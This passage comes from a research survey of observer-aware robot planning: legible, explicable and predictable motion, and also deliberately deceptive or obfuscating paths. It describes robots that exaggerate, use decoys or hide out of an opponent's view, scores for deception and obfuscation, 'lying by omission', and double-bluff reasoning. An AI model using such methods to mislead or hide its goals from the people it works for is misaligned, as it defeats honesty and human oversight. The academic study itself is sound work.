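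Another study, with 313 people, compared the three strategies by showing each person part of a single path. As the theory predicts, exaggeration deceived the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. But many people who saw the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. A path that makes the goals equally likely in the model may therefore leave some people sure of the right goal and others sure of the wrong one, rather than uncertain.

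Exaggeration also worked with a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, in a study with 120 people. When the arm began to turn toward the other bottle, some viewers said it was only adjusting its angle. A few guessed the right bottle from the start, but because they misunderstood how the arm worked.

Twelve people then played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for before the robot did. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterward, participants rated it as a better opponent and trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, but that difference is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the 12 didn't think the robot had deceived them on purpose, and three of them thought the arm had to move that way.

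The study is small, but the drop in trust matters for robots that also have to cooperate with the people they play against. One participant's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them. Dragan and colleagues found that exaggeration stops working when a robot deceives the same person repeatedly.

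The same calculations can help a robot avoid misleading people by accident. In Dragan's tea-making study, some participants thought an efficient reach had started toward the wrong cup. A robot that can predict this impression can choose another movement.

### Friends and opponents in one audience

How clear a movement is can depend on where the observer is. Dragan's thesis describes a reaching movement that is clear to someone across the table from the robot but much less clear to someone beside it. If two observers have different views of the robot, it may be able to inform one and not the other.

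Suppose a friend sees only row 0 of the grid and an opponent sees only the rows above it. The robot goes right, comes back, goes up four times and then turns right. After the first move, the friend gives B a probability of 0.88. The opponent sees the robot going straight up and can't tell A from B until it turns at the top. The detour adds two moves. The friend also has to decide on B right after the first move, because under the formula the probability falls back to 0.5 when the robot returns.

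Yammanuru and colleagues plan such movements in open space. Each observer sees a fixed region and has a weight between −1 and 1, which is positive for friends and negative for opponents. The aim is to maximize

Σ (friend's weight × legibility) + Σ (size of opponent's weight × illegibility)

where each score covers only the part of the path that the observer can see. The planner starts with a straight line and repeatedly tries random variations. It can deal with an opponent by suggesting a decoy or by staying out of their sight.

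A limited view matters even when the only observer is a friend. In one scene, the path that would be most legible to someone who sees everything scored 0.333, because it kept away from the region the friend could see. A straight line scored 0.440, and the new planner's path scored 0.452. The planner improved so little on the straight line because staying in view meant moving toward the wrong goals.

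The next table shows three scenes with a friend and an opponent. A successful path has a high score for the friend and a low one for the opponent.

| Scene | Path | Legibility to the friend | Legibility to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Opponent (−0.25) sees all that the friend (1) sees, and more | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
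| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Friend (0.25) sees all that the opponent (−1) sees, and more | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The planner does well when each observer can see something that the other can't. The zero for avoidance overstates how well it works, because Yammanuru and colleagues assign the true goal a probability of zero if the observer sees nothing, even though an opponent who sees nothing can still guess the goal.

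When one view contains the other, the planner misleads the friend along with the opponent. This may be worthwhile if the opponent matters more, as in the last scene. But in the middle scene the friend has four times the opponent's weight, and the planner still chooses a path that is less legible to both. The straight line scores better there on the researchers' own objective, at 0.57 against 0.54. The search started from that line, so the problem seems to be the planner rather than the scene. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's settings need tuning. All of these scores come from the formula for the observer's beliefs, and the study didn't test the paths on people.

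## Putting the properties in one Bayesian model

The formulas for revealing or hiding a goal divide all of the observer's belief among the listed goals, but a real observer can also conclude that the list is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues add this possibility to the observer's hypotheses, which lets them define explicability, legibility and predictability for a single observer.

### Several models and a reserve hypothesis

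In their framework, the observer has a set of models of the agent, each with its own account of the agent's abilities, costs, starting state and goal. The observer gives each model M a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(M | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | M) × P(M)

The set includes an unknown-agent hypothesis, M<sub>0</sub>, under which none of the other models is right. An observer who doesn't know what kind of agent this is has no reason to expect one behavior more than another, so M<sub>0</sub> gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the agent moved at random. Noisy rationality does the same when β is 0. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the observer initially finds M<sub>0</sub> less likely than the other models.

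They call the agent's task a generalized human-aware planning problem. It consists of the agent's own model, the observer's models, their prior probabilities, a rule for how likely each model makes a behavior, and a cost function. A solution is a behavior that the agent can carry out and that has the lowest cost. The cost can depend on the observer's beliefs at every step, so almost any objective fits this definition. The substance lies in the scores that Sreedharan and colleagues propose:

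- explicability = 1 − P(M<sub>0</sub> | prefix)
- legibility = P(the parameter has its true value | prefix)
- predictability = P(the actual rest of the behavior | prefix)
- deception = −P(the agent's true model | prefix)
- obfuscation = the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the models

The parameter in the legibility score is usually the goal, but it can be any feature of the agent. Its probability is the total for all the models, other than M<sub>0</sub>, that have the feature right. To be explicable, legible or predictable, the agent minimizes

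Σ α<sub>i</sub> × (1 − score after i actions)

where the weights α<sub>i</sub> determine which moments matter.

### A suspicious observer on the grid

Suppose the observer of the grid robot starts with a belief of 0.45 in B, 0.45 in A and 0.10 in the unknown-agent hypothesis. The robot could step left and right along the bottom row any number of times, so there are infinitely many routes, and they can't all have the same positive probability. We can instead use weights, which don't have to add up to 1. Let each prefix have a weight of exp(−extra moves) under A and under B, and a constant weight of 0.2 under the unknown-agent hypothesis.

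In the corridor, the robot has made two extra moves if it is going to B and six if it is going to A. Multiplying each prior by its weight gives 0.45 × exp(−2) = 0.061 for B, 0.45 × exp(−6) = 0.001 for A, and 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 for the unknown agent. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the beliefs in the third row.

| Moves so far | Belief in B | Belief in A | Belief in unknown agent |
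|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Right, right | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Right three times, up | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Right three times, left, right, up | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The robot is in the same corridor cell in the last two rows, but in the last row it hesitated on the way there. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives B a probability of 0.98 in both cases, but in this model the hesitation makes the unknown agent the most probable explanation.

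Predictability responds less to this suspicion. Inside the corridor, the robot can't turn back, because it can't move down and has no room to step sideways. Its only possible next four moves are up three times and then left, so even an agent that moved at random would make them. They can be less sure that the robot will then stop, because a robot on its way to A would pass through B and continue. The general formula is

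P(rest | prefix) = Σ P(rest | prefix, M) × P(M | prefix)

with the sum running over all models. (Sreedharan and colleagues print the prior P(M) at the end, but an observer who has seen the prefix should use the updated belief.) A behavior can therefore be hard to predict even if each model makes a firm prediction, when the predictions differ.

### Why inexplicable plans are also illegible

Legibility measures only part of the probability that explicability measures, so it can never exceed explicability. Because the observer's beliefs add up to 1, if the unknown agent has a probability of 0.70, the true goal has at most 0.30. Sreedharan and colleagues state this result as "Inexplicable plans are also illegible."

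The result doesn't hold in the earlier work on legibility because that work in effect gives M<sub>0</sub> a prior of zero. The probabilities of the listed goals then always sum to one, and a detour can only move probability from one goal to another. This is why Dragan and Srinivasa's planner could exaggerate without limit until they added a cap on cost. With M<sub>0</sub> included, a detour can also move probability to M<sub>0</sub>, which limits exaggeration even without the cap.

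The strength of that reason depends on how much prior probability the observer gives to the unknown agent. If that prior is 0.01 and A and B share the rest, an observer who sees the agent in the corridor gives B a probability of 0.95, even though the corridor is not a route the observer expects. The result therefore applies to the new explicability score and doesn't show that every plan outside the expected set hides its goal.

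*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, an earlier version of the work, includes a study in which people saw part of an office robot's path and said whether it was going to fetch coffee, fetch mail or do neither. Of the 31 who saw an ordinary path to the coffee, 28 answered correctly. Another 30 saw a roundabout path from which the robot could still reach the coffee but no longer the mail, and 27 of them chose "neither."

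These are large differences, but the set-up encouraged participants to answer "neither." The researchers told them that the robot might have other tasks and placed a plant and a trash bin in the picture, one in the direction of each path. Someone who thought the robot was going to empty the trash would also have answered "neither." The study had no group who believed that coffee and mail were the only possibilities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown-agent hypothesis.

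### Two further predictions

In the new framework, a plan's explicability also depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose there are N possible plans and the observer has one explicit model with noisy rationality. Dividing the probability of a plan under that model by its probability under M<sub>0</sub> gives

exp(−β × cost of the plan) / average of exp(−β × cost) over all N plans

Adding plans that are better than this average raises the average and makes the original plan less explicable, even though its distance from the expected plan hasn't changed. Sreedharan and colleagues find this intuitive, because an agent that ignores many better options is more surprising than one that ignores a few.

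In the test of this prediction, people saw two nearly identical maps side by side, with the same odd path on both, and rated their surprise from 0 to 10. Surprise averaged 8.2 for the map with more alternative routes and 7.6 for the other (p = 0.04). This is weak support because the difference is small and the analysis excluded 12 of the 34 participants because they did not describe the expected path as a straight line.

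The other prediction is that explicability doesn't depend on how many models account for the behavior, as long as their total probability is the same. Participants who saw a path that fit both coffee and mail were about as surprised as those who saw a path that fit only coffee, averaging 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.4). With only 32 and 31 people in the groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

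### Recovering the older definitions

Each older definition follows from the new scores if we restrict what the observer believes.

| Older definition | Observer's explicit models | Prior of M<sub>0</sub> | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability as yes or no | One, possibly wrong | Above zero | Only optimal plans are possible, and only the complete plan counts |
| Explicability as a cost gap | One, possibly wrong | Above zero | Noisy rationality, and only the complete plan counts |
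| Legibility (Dragan and Srinivasa) | One for each goal, including the true one | Zero | Noisy rationality, and early steps have more weight |
| t-predictability (Fisac and colleagues) | One, the agent's own | Zero | Noisy rationality, and only step t has weight |

In the second row, the framework recovers the ranking of plans but not the exact values. Sreedharan and colleagues write that explicability is proportional to exp(−β × cost gap). But the observer's belief in the explicit model has to be divided by a total that includes M<sub>0</sub> and varies from plan to plan. The score therefore isn't proportional to that exponential, though it still rises whenever the cost gap shrinks.

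The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives a predictability score of 1 divided by the number of completions. The new formula gives the same value if the observer has one model and considers all completions equally likely. For example, after one move right on the grid, five shortest completions remain, each with a probability of 1/5.

### Deception and confusion

The deception score is less useful than the others when the agent's true model is missing from the observer's set. The grid robot's true model includes the carpet, which the observer has never thought of. The observer therefore gives that model zero probability whatever the robot does, and every route gets the maximum deception score. This supports the idea, discussed by Sreedharan and colleagues, that explicable behavior is a white lie, but it also makes the corridor equally deceptive.

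They suggest a milder policy, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. They call this lying by omission, because the agent leaves the observer's false belief uncorrected but doesn't change its behavior to fit it. The grid robot would take the corridor, since that is its only optimal route.

A planner that maximizes entropy would add a pointless detour, although an agent that wants to avoid attention should avoid one. If the robot goes up four times, the observer is split between A and B, and the entropy is 0.78. If it first goes right and back left, the probability of the unknown agent, M<sub>0</sub>, rises from 0.02 to 0.14, and the entropy rises to 1.00. Leaving M<sub>0</sub> out of the entropy would remove the incentive to detour.

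### Repeated encounters

The framework covers a single encounter. For legibility and predictability, the observer could start the next encounter with the beliefs from the last one, but that doesn't work for explicability. If the observer knows that the robot keeps the same goal and sees it take the corridor on three trips, the belief in the unknown agent rises from 0.24 to 0.33 and then to 0.42, though a person would more likely get used to the detour. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people form a new hypothesis that explains the behavior, such as a carpet, and use it from then on. M<sub>0</sub> can represent the need for a new hypothesis, but it doesn't provide one.

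### A decision process with an observer

Sreedharan and colleagues define what an agent should aim for but don't provide a planner. Miura and Zilberstein, working at the same time, start from a standard planning model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. In their observer-aware version, the reward can also depend on what the observer believes:

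reward = R(state, action, observer's belief)

The belief is a probability distribution over types. A type is any fixed characteristic of the agent, such as its goal or whether it can lift a certain object. The designer also specifies how the observer's belief follows from the history of states and actions. With a Bayesian observer, each step multiplies the belief in a type by the probability that an agent of that type would have acted this way. Miura and Zilberstein mostly use the rule from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in which

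P(action | state, type) ∝ exp(β × best expected return after this action)

Other rules also fit the model. Persiani and Hellström, for example, judge a goal by dividing the cost of its optimal plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. With a ratio instead of a difference, a two-move detour counts for less on a long trip than on a short one.

Changing the types and the reward gives different behaviors.

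| Behavior | Types | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Possible goals | Minus the distance between the belief and certainty about the true goal |
| Transparent | Possible goals | Minus the cost of each step until the belief in the true goal passes a threshold |
| Explicable | Possible goals and a random agent | Minus the belief in the random agent |
| Simulating | Possible goals | Higher for more belief in a false goal |
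| Dissimulating | Possible goals | Entropy of the belief, plus the reward for the task |
| Showing an ability | Able, unable | Higher for more belief in "able" |
| Predictable in the older sense | None needed | The ordinary reward for the task |

Fisac and colleagues' t-predictability is harder to include. The observer has to guess a whole trajectory, so each possible trajectory needs its own type, as Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge. For a goal ten cells right and ten cells up on an open grid, there are 184,756 shortest routes alone.

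In one example, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, and the types are "aware of the pedestrian" and "unaware." The most legible policy for an aware car is to brake immediately to a complete stop. In a variant, the pedestrian is so far from the crosswalk that the car doesn't need to slow down, and the types are "crosswalk close to the pedestrian" and "crosswalk far away." The most legible policy is now to speed up, because a car that might have to stop soon wouldn't do that. The pedestrian might well find this alarming, so a designer has to consider more than which type the observer will infer.

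### Combining objectives

Since every property is now a reward, a designer can add the rewards together. In one maze, Miura and Zilberstein's legible agent moves away from both goals to show which one it isn't pursuing. When they include a random agent among the types and add a reward for explicability, the agent still makes a detour, but a smaller one. A robot rewarded for showing that it can handle an awkward block may pick the block up and put it down repeatedly. Adding a reward for explicability limits how often it does this.

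The suspicious observer on the grid shows how much the random type can matter. Suppose the robot minimizes

cost to the robot + w × Σ (1 − belief in B)

where the sum runs over all its steps. The corridor has a cost of 9 and a belief shortfall of 1.76. Going right twice and then up has a cost of 10 and a shortfall of 0.45. The robot therefore takes the expected route once w is above about 0.76. If the observer never suspects an unknown agent, the shortfalls are only 0.25 and 0.21, and w has to be above 28 before the robot gives up the corridor.

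### How hard the problem is

Ordinary planning methods for Markov decision processes require the reward to depend only on the current state and action. Here it depends on the whole history, through the observer's belief. Methods for partially observable processes don't fit either, because they track the agent's own uncertainty and usually need the expected reward to be a linear function of belief, which a distance from certainty is not.

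Faria and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rewarding each action for how clearly it indicates the current target, whatever the observer already believes. This simplification means the agent can't tell when the observer has understood and further signals are unnecessary.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning for a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete. Their result is about deciding whether some policy reaches a given value within a limited number of steps, provided that the reward isn't too hard to calculate. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly in exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest of these.

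The upper limit holds because a computer can go through the tree of possible outcomes one branch at a time without storing all of it. To show that the problem is this hard, Miura and Zilberstein turn a known hard problem into a planning problem. The known problem is to decide whether a logical statement of the form "for every value of x, there is a value of y such that …" is true. The agent chooses the "there is" values and chance chooses the "for every" values. Each variable has its own type, which the observer rules out if the variable is set to false. The observer's final belief therefore records all the choices, and the reward is 1 if they make the formula after "such that" true. The agent can guarantee this reward only if the whole statement is true.

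The construction shows that the difficulty comes from the observer's belief, which depends on everything the agent has done. Even if actions are deterministic and the agent must choose them based only on its current state, the problem remains NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

An exact search failed to solve some maze and crosswalk problems within an hour. A method based on random simulations found more interpretable policies than the ordinary optimal policy in every problem except an explicability task, where the ordinary policy was already best. These experiments tested the planner, not people's reactions.

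The simulation method does not guarantee how good its answer will be after a limited time. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) provides two methods with theoretical guarantees. Both replace the continuous range of possible beliefs with a regular grid of points. One updates the whole grid, while the other concentrates on promising states and performs about as well as the simulation method when time is short.

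*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) lets the agent send messages as well as act. The resulting planning problem is also intractable in the worst case, and Miura and Zilberstein reduce the computation by planning physical actions and messages separately.

### Observers who see only part

Miura and Zilberstein's observer sees the state of the world at every step. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet instead give the observer signals that depend on the agent's action and the state it leads to. At each step, the observer estimates the state by working out where an agent that behaves as expected could have gone, then discarding the possibilities that don't fit the new signal.

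The other change is to replace the fixed type with a target variable whose value can change at every step, so it can be the agent's next action or next state. This solves the problem with predictability, because the variable has only as many values as there are actions or states, and the planner doesn't need a type for every trajectory. As in the earlier mazes of Lepers and colleagues, the observer guesses one step at a time and the agent tries to minimize wrong guesses.

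Lepers, Thomas and Buffet prove that their model can express every observer-aware problem that uses the rule from Baker and colleagues, and that it is still PSPACE-complete. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati's planning problem with partial signals is much harder (EXPSPACE-complete) because it sets no limit on the length of the plan and describes states by combinations of facts, so a short description can stand for an enormous number of states. The newer results are for a limited number of steps and a full list of states.

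In the maze with three goals and one visible row, an agent going to the left goal heads for the leftmost visible cell. It then goes out of sight and comes back several times before continuing, because each appearance strengthens the observer's belief about its goal. In a smaller maze, it doesn't repeat its appearances, since it will reach the goal soon anyway. The observer also learns from not seeing the agent. If an agent with the middle goal would probably have crossed a certain visible cell by now, an empty cell is evidence against that goal. When the observer sees an agent in a visible cell only half the time, the agent may take a longer path through more of these cells.

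The table compares the new planner with an ordinary optimal policy. The figures are total penalties, so lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary optimal policy | Observer-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | 4.12 | 3.59 |
| Legibility, middle goal | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| Legibility, unreliable view | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Explicability | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Predictable actions | 3.41 | 1.61 |
| Predictable positions | 8.40 | 2.46 |

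The gains are modest for legibility and large for predictability. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet emphasize the comparison with a third policy, which makes occasional random errors and does much worse than the other two. Comparing with the ordinary optimal policy is fairer because it shows what the agent gains by taking the observer into account.

An agent rewarded only for its effect on the observer's beliefs may never reach its goal. This happened in another maze, where the agent was rewarded only for making its actions predictable. It went to a hidden spot where it could choose "down" forever without moving. The observer thought it was somewhere else and correctly predicted "down" every time. Adding a small penalty for every step solves this, because an endless run then has an infinite total penalty.

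The target variable can describe something other than the agent. If an observer wants to know which doors in a building are unlocked, a robot can show this by going out of sight and reappearing somewhere it could have reached only through those doors. It can also reveal the position of an intruder the observer can't see by approaching the intruder along a path the observer can see.

LORIA's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025), from the laboratory in Nancy where the three researchers work, describes a further improvement to the planner. The 2025 preprint treats each belief separately because the best achievable value can jump as the observer's belief changes. The newer version also uses limits on how fast that value can change, so a result for one belief provides bounds for similar ones.

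### What the frameworks share and what they need

| | Generalized human-aware planning | Observer-aware decision process | Version for partial views |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer is unsure of | The agent's whole model | A fixed type | The state and a target variable that can change |
| What the observer sees | Everything | Every state, and usually every action | Signals |
| Unknown-agent hypothesis | Built in | Optional, as a random type | Optional, as a random target value |
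| What a predictable agent makes easy to guess | The rest of the behavior | The rest of the trajectory, with a type for each | The next action or state |
| Planning method | None | Exact, sampling and approximate methods | Search between upper and lower bounds |

The first framework explains more about how the concepts are related. It shows that researchers could treat explicability and legibility separately only because their assumptions excluded one of them, either by giving the observer a single model or by ruling out M<sub>0</sub>. Planning with this framework is difficult partly because the predictability penalty for an early step depends on everything the agent does later. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a planner could therefore calculate the penalty only after finding a complete path to the goal.

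The decision-process models make planning possible by narrowing the situation. Miura and Zilberstein show this by starting from a general model of two agents that reason about each other, which is far harder to solve. It reduces to theirs under five assumptions:

- The observer only watches and never acts.
- The agent knows how the observer reasons.
- The observer sees every state and action.
- The agent sees every state.
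- The reward depends only on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

The 2025 extension relaxes only the third assumption. The first is doubtful even in the crosswalk example, because a real pedestrian may stop or step back when the car speeds up. The second is the hardest to meet in practice, because the agent needs numerical values for the observer's prior beliefs and expectations. In both frameworks, the observer also interprets the agent's behavior as if the agent weren't trying to influence them, unless the designer uses a more elaborate observer model.

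Transparency as disclosure does not fit well in any of these models. A display of the robot's decisions could be modeled as a message that changes the observer's beliefs, but the reward would depend only on those beliefs. So a misleading display that produced the same beliefs would earn the same reward as an accurate one.

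## When the real observer differs from the assumed one

Almost every calculation so far assumes an observer who only watches and whose beliefs the agent knows. Real observers get used to a robot's habits. They may suspect that it is signaling to them or tricking them, and they can ask it questions or get in its way. The agent also has to estimate their beliefs, and some researchers have tried using a language model to do this.

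### Learning how a robot moves

Dragan tested whether people can learn what to expect from a robot by watching it, which the thesis calls familiarization. Dragan showed 25 people videos of HERB, the two-armed robot from the legibility studies, reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table, and told them to try to learn how it moves. Before and after this training, they looked at three clearly different reaches and picked the one they expected. One of the three was always HERB's own, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

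This group saw motion that people already found fairly natural. For a second group of 24, Dragan changed the cost function so that the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would.

| Motion | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly natural | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural | 34% | 48% |

Both gains are statistically significant, but they are modest for people who had just studied a single kind of movement. With the natural motion, participants were right 84% of the time in situations from the training videos and didn't improve when the bottle stood in a new place at the edge of the range, yet they felt confident they could predict the robot. With the less natural motion, when a test included the natural reach as an option, more people still chose it after training (48%) than chose the reach they had studied (43%).

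More practice didn't help. Dragan repeated the second experiment with 21 and 29 examples, and people did worse after 29 than after 13. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because people learned from the first test what to pay attention to during training.

None of these reaches was exaggerated to reveal its goal, so the experiments don't show whether legible motion becomes predictable, in the older sense of expected, once people have seen enough of it. On the grid it probably would, because an observer who has often seen the robot go right first on its way to B will come to expect that move, which still reveals the goal. But going right first is also efficient. An exaggerated reach is inefficient, like the motion that people never fully learned to expect. The arm also swings right or left depending on what else is on the table, so the observer would have to learn the rule behind the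 movements, and Dragan's participants had trouble with new situations.

Getting used to a robot also has a risk. In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After training they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half were now too close to be safe. Training's effect on the number of people who stood too close just missed significance (p = 0.059). Dragan concludes that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

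### Getting used to surprises

People can also stop minding an odd habit without learning to foresee it. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, assume that an inexplicable plan surprises someone most the first time and less with every repetition. Over T encounters, the total is

total surprise = first surprise × (1 − γ<sup>T</sup>) / (1 − γ)

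where 1 − γ is the probability that the person ignores the oddity from then on. With γ at 0.9, ten encounters count as much as 6.5 first ones, and no number of encounters can count as more than ten.

The agent's own costs don't fade in this way, so it has less reason to conform the longer the relationship lasts. The grid robot's six-move route has a cost of 10, and the corridor, which is two moves longer than the observer expects, has a cost of 9. With Zhang and colleagues' weighted sum of cost and distance, the robot conforms on a single trip if the weight α is above 0.5. If surprise is discounted, α has to be above 0.77 for ten trips and above 2.5 for fifty.

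Kulkarni and colleagues use the formula to decide when it is worth changing the environment instead. In their example, a robot waiter has to go around two tables, but customers expect it to pass between them. Two barriers would make the detour look normal. Their planner leaves the room unchanged if each customer sees the robot once, but installs the barriers if customers may see it ten times, because they only have to be installed once. In a delivery problem, the available changes made the robot's behavior more explicable but gave it extra work on every run, so the planner changed the environment for short periods but not for fifty repetitions.

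The researchers chose γ themselves and didn't test the discount on people. It also has the opposite effect from the unknown-agent hypothesis, under which each trip through the corridor makes the observer more suspicious. Either could happen. A customer who sees the waiter arrive safely every time has a reason to stop caring about its route, while someone whose food keeps arriving late might become more suspicious. The discount, however, doesn't depend on how the encounters turn out.

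### Observers who suspect a trick

Most goal recognition methods assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. Miura and Zilberstein point out that this is a strange assumption to build into a deceptive agent. Suppose there are two possible goals, X and Y, and an agent with goal X moves toward Y to mislead the observer. An observer who believes the agent doesn't know it is being watched will conclude that the goal is Y, but one who knows the agent wants to manipulate them will treat the same move as evidence for X.

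On the grid, let B be X and A be Y. The robot wants to reach B and starts by going left, which reduces the probability of B to 0.12 for an unsuspecting observer. Now suppose that the observer thinks the robot is a deceiver with probability *q*, and that a deceiver opens the way an honest robot with the other goal would. Then

P(B | left) = 0.12 × (1 − *q*) + 0.88 × *q*

The trick works as long as *q* is below one half. At one half, the observer learns nothing from the move. An observer who is certain of the deception gives B a probability of 0.88, the same as if an honest robot had gone right.

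A robot that expects this suspicion can double bluff by going right after all. The observer can expect that too, and so on. Researchers number these steps as levels.

| Level | Who is reasoning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent going to B, unaware of the observer | It goes right |
| 1 | Observer who assumes a level 0 agent | Left means A |
| 2 | Agent going to B that wants to deceive a level 1 observer | It goes left |
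| 3 | Observer who expects a level 2 agent | Left means B |
| 4 | Agent going to B that wants to deceive a level 3 observer | It goes right |

Each level of suspicion reverses what the observer infers from the move, so a deceptive agent has to know exactly how many levels its observer reasons through. If it is off by one level, it reveals its goal. The robot can avoid this problem by going up four times, as it would for either goal. This is the secure plan from the discussion of obfuscation. It can't convince an observer that the goal is A, but it reveals nothing to an observer at any level.

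There is little evidence on how many levels people use. Dragan's bottle-grabbing game had only one deceptive round, so it can't show how the players would have interpreted the robot's next move. The thesis describes repeated deception as a game-theoretic problem that the researchers had only begun to study.

### Observers who expect a signal

Extra levels do much less harm when the agent wants to be understood, because they no longer reverse the meaning of a move. They can even make some goals easier to convey. Suppose the grid again has a third goal, C, straight ahead at (0,4). An ordinary observer never gives C a probability above one third.

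An observer who knows that the robot is trying to make its goal clear can treat a move up as evidence for C, because a robot going to A or B would probably have gone left or right to show this. Suppose the robot chooses each possible first move with a probability proportional to the probability that an ordinary observer would assign to its true goal after seeing that move. A robot going to C then goes up 61% of the time, and one going to A or B does so 27% of the time. For an observer who knows this, one move up raises the probability of C from 0.33 to 0.53.

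Theories of language give a similar explanation of how listeners understand more than a speaker's literal words. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (2018) applies this reasoning to a game in which each player assumes the other is cooperating and infers the other's private information from their actions. An action can convey more when the players reason more deeply.

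Sreedharan and colleagues expect observers who know that an agent is modeling them to be more tolerant of detours, because they may take a detour as an attempt to communicate. These observers also have more to reason about, since they must consider what the agent thinks they believe as well as the possibility that none of their models of the agent is right. Sreedharan and colleagues leave this extra layer of beliefs about beliefs out of their framework, but they think a limited amount of it would be worth studying, since communication makes most sense when the observer expects it.

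Nobody has established how many levels are needed. Miura and Zilberstein mostly plan for a level 1 observer, although their framework accepts any rule for the observer's beliefs, including a recursive one. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), which simulates a signaler and a receiver working on a joint task, gives one reason to hope that a few levels are enough. Each extra level of reasoning takes more computation than the last. But if both partners reason about what the two of them should do together, they can often work out from the task what an ambiguous signal means, so they depend less on deep recursion.

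### Combining actions and messages

Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot may hesitate because it is being careful, giving way, changing its plan or failing. When no movement can make the reason clear, they recommend that the robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification.

In Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 paper on planning with messages, the agent chooses one action and one message at each step, though it may choose to send no message. Messages may have a cost but don't change the physical world. The observer updates their beliefs using the probability that an agent with each goal would take that action and the probability that it would send that message.

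In the experiments, the observer assumes that the agent sends a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time and no message the other 50%. If the grid robot could announce either "A" or "B", one announcement of "B" would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8. An announcement of "B" together with a move to the right would raise it to 0.97. The assumed observer also treats each repeated message as new evidence, so saying "B" three times without moving would raise the probability to 0.98. A person would hardly learn that much from the repetitions.

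The timing of a message can matter. One maze has five goals, A to E, each with a color and a shape, and the agent is heading for C, a green square. Its first moves make B and D unlikely. The message "green" then rules out E, and "square" rules out A. If the agent had sent "green" at the start, A, C and D would all still have been possible, so it is better to wait until the agent's movement has made some goals unlikely.

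Messages can also clarify ambiguous behavior. In another example, a robot arm sorts garbage but sometimes drops things in the wrong bin. Someone who finds a diaper in the compost can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot thinks diapers are compostable. If the robot announces which bin it is aiming for, the person can tell which explanation is right.

Planning actions and messages together is slow because every action can be paired with every message. Miura and Zilberstein therefore have the search choose the message first and then the action, or the other way around. The search then tries a bad message, such as a false color, only a few times instead of once with every action. On 60 random mazes and 30 sorting problems, splitting the choice clearly improved results for some of the sorting problems, made less difference in the mazes and rarely made results worse. The experiments had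 no human participants, and the researchers call user studies of their observer models an important next step.

### Observers who act

The agent in this model can speak, but the observer can only stay silent and do nothing. Miura and Zilberstein simplified the model from a more general one, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process. In the general model, an agent could work out what a person would do in response to a signal, and leave the signal out if it wouldn't help.

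In the grid example, treating the observer as passive ignores how they might act on their beliefs. Suppose someone wants to cross the corridor and will wait if they realize the robot is about to enter it. An announcement might then be worth more than its effect on their beliefs, because it changes whether the robot has to stop. If the person is going to wait anyway, the announcement is wasted. A reward that depends only on beliefs can't distinguish these cases.

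Robots that share a task with people need some way to handle this. Liu and colleagues' robot arm helps a user who is also steering. It responds to each input as it comes but doesn't predict how the user will react.

### What people read into behavior

Even a passive observer may have beliefs that a designer wouldn't think of. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake by trial and error. Their comments covered four themes: the agent's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the agent's reward didn't include safety. A second study, in which 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot that pushed medication across a table, produced 816 responses and supported the same four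 themes.

In the first study, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it as if it were human. They acknowledged this and used more neutral questions in the second study. Still, a designer who derived the goal set from the reward function alone would have left out a goal that observers considered. Persiani and Hellström also leave open whether their model of legibility, which assumes a rational agent, captures how people judge robots.

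### Language models as stand-in observers

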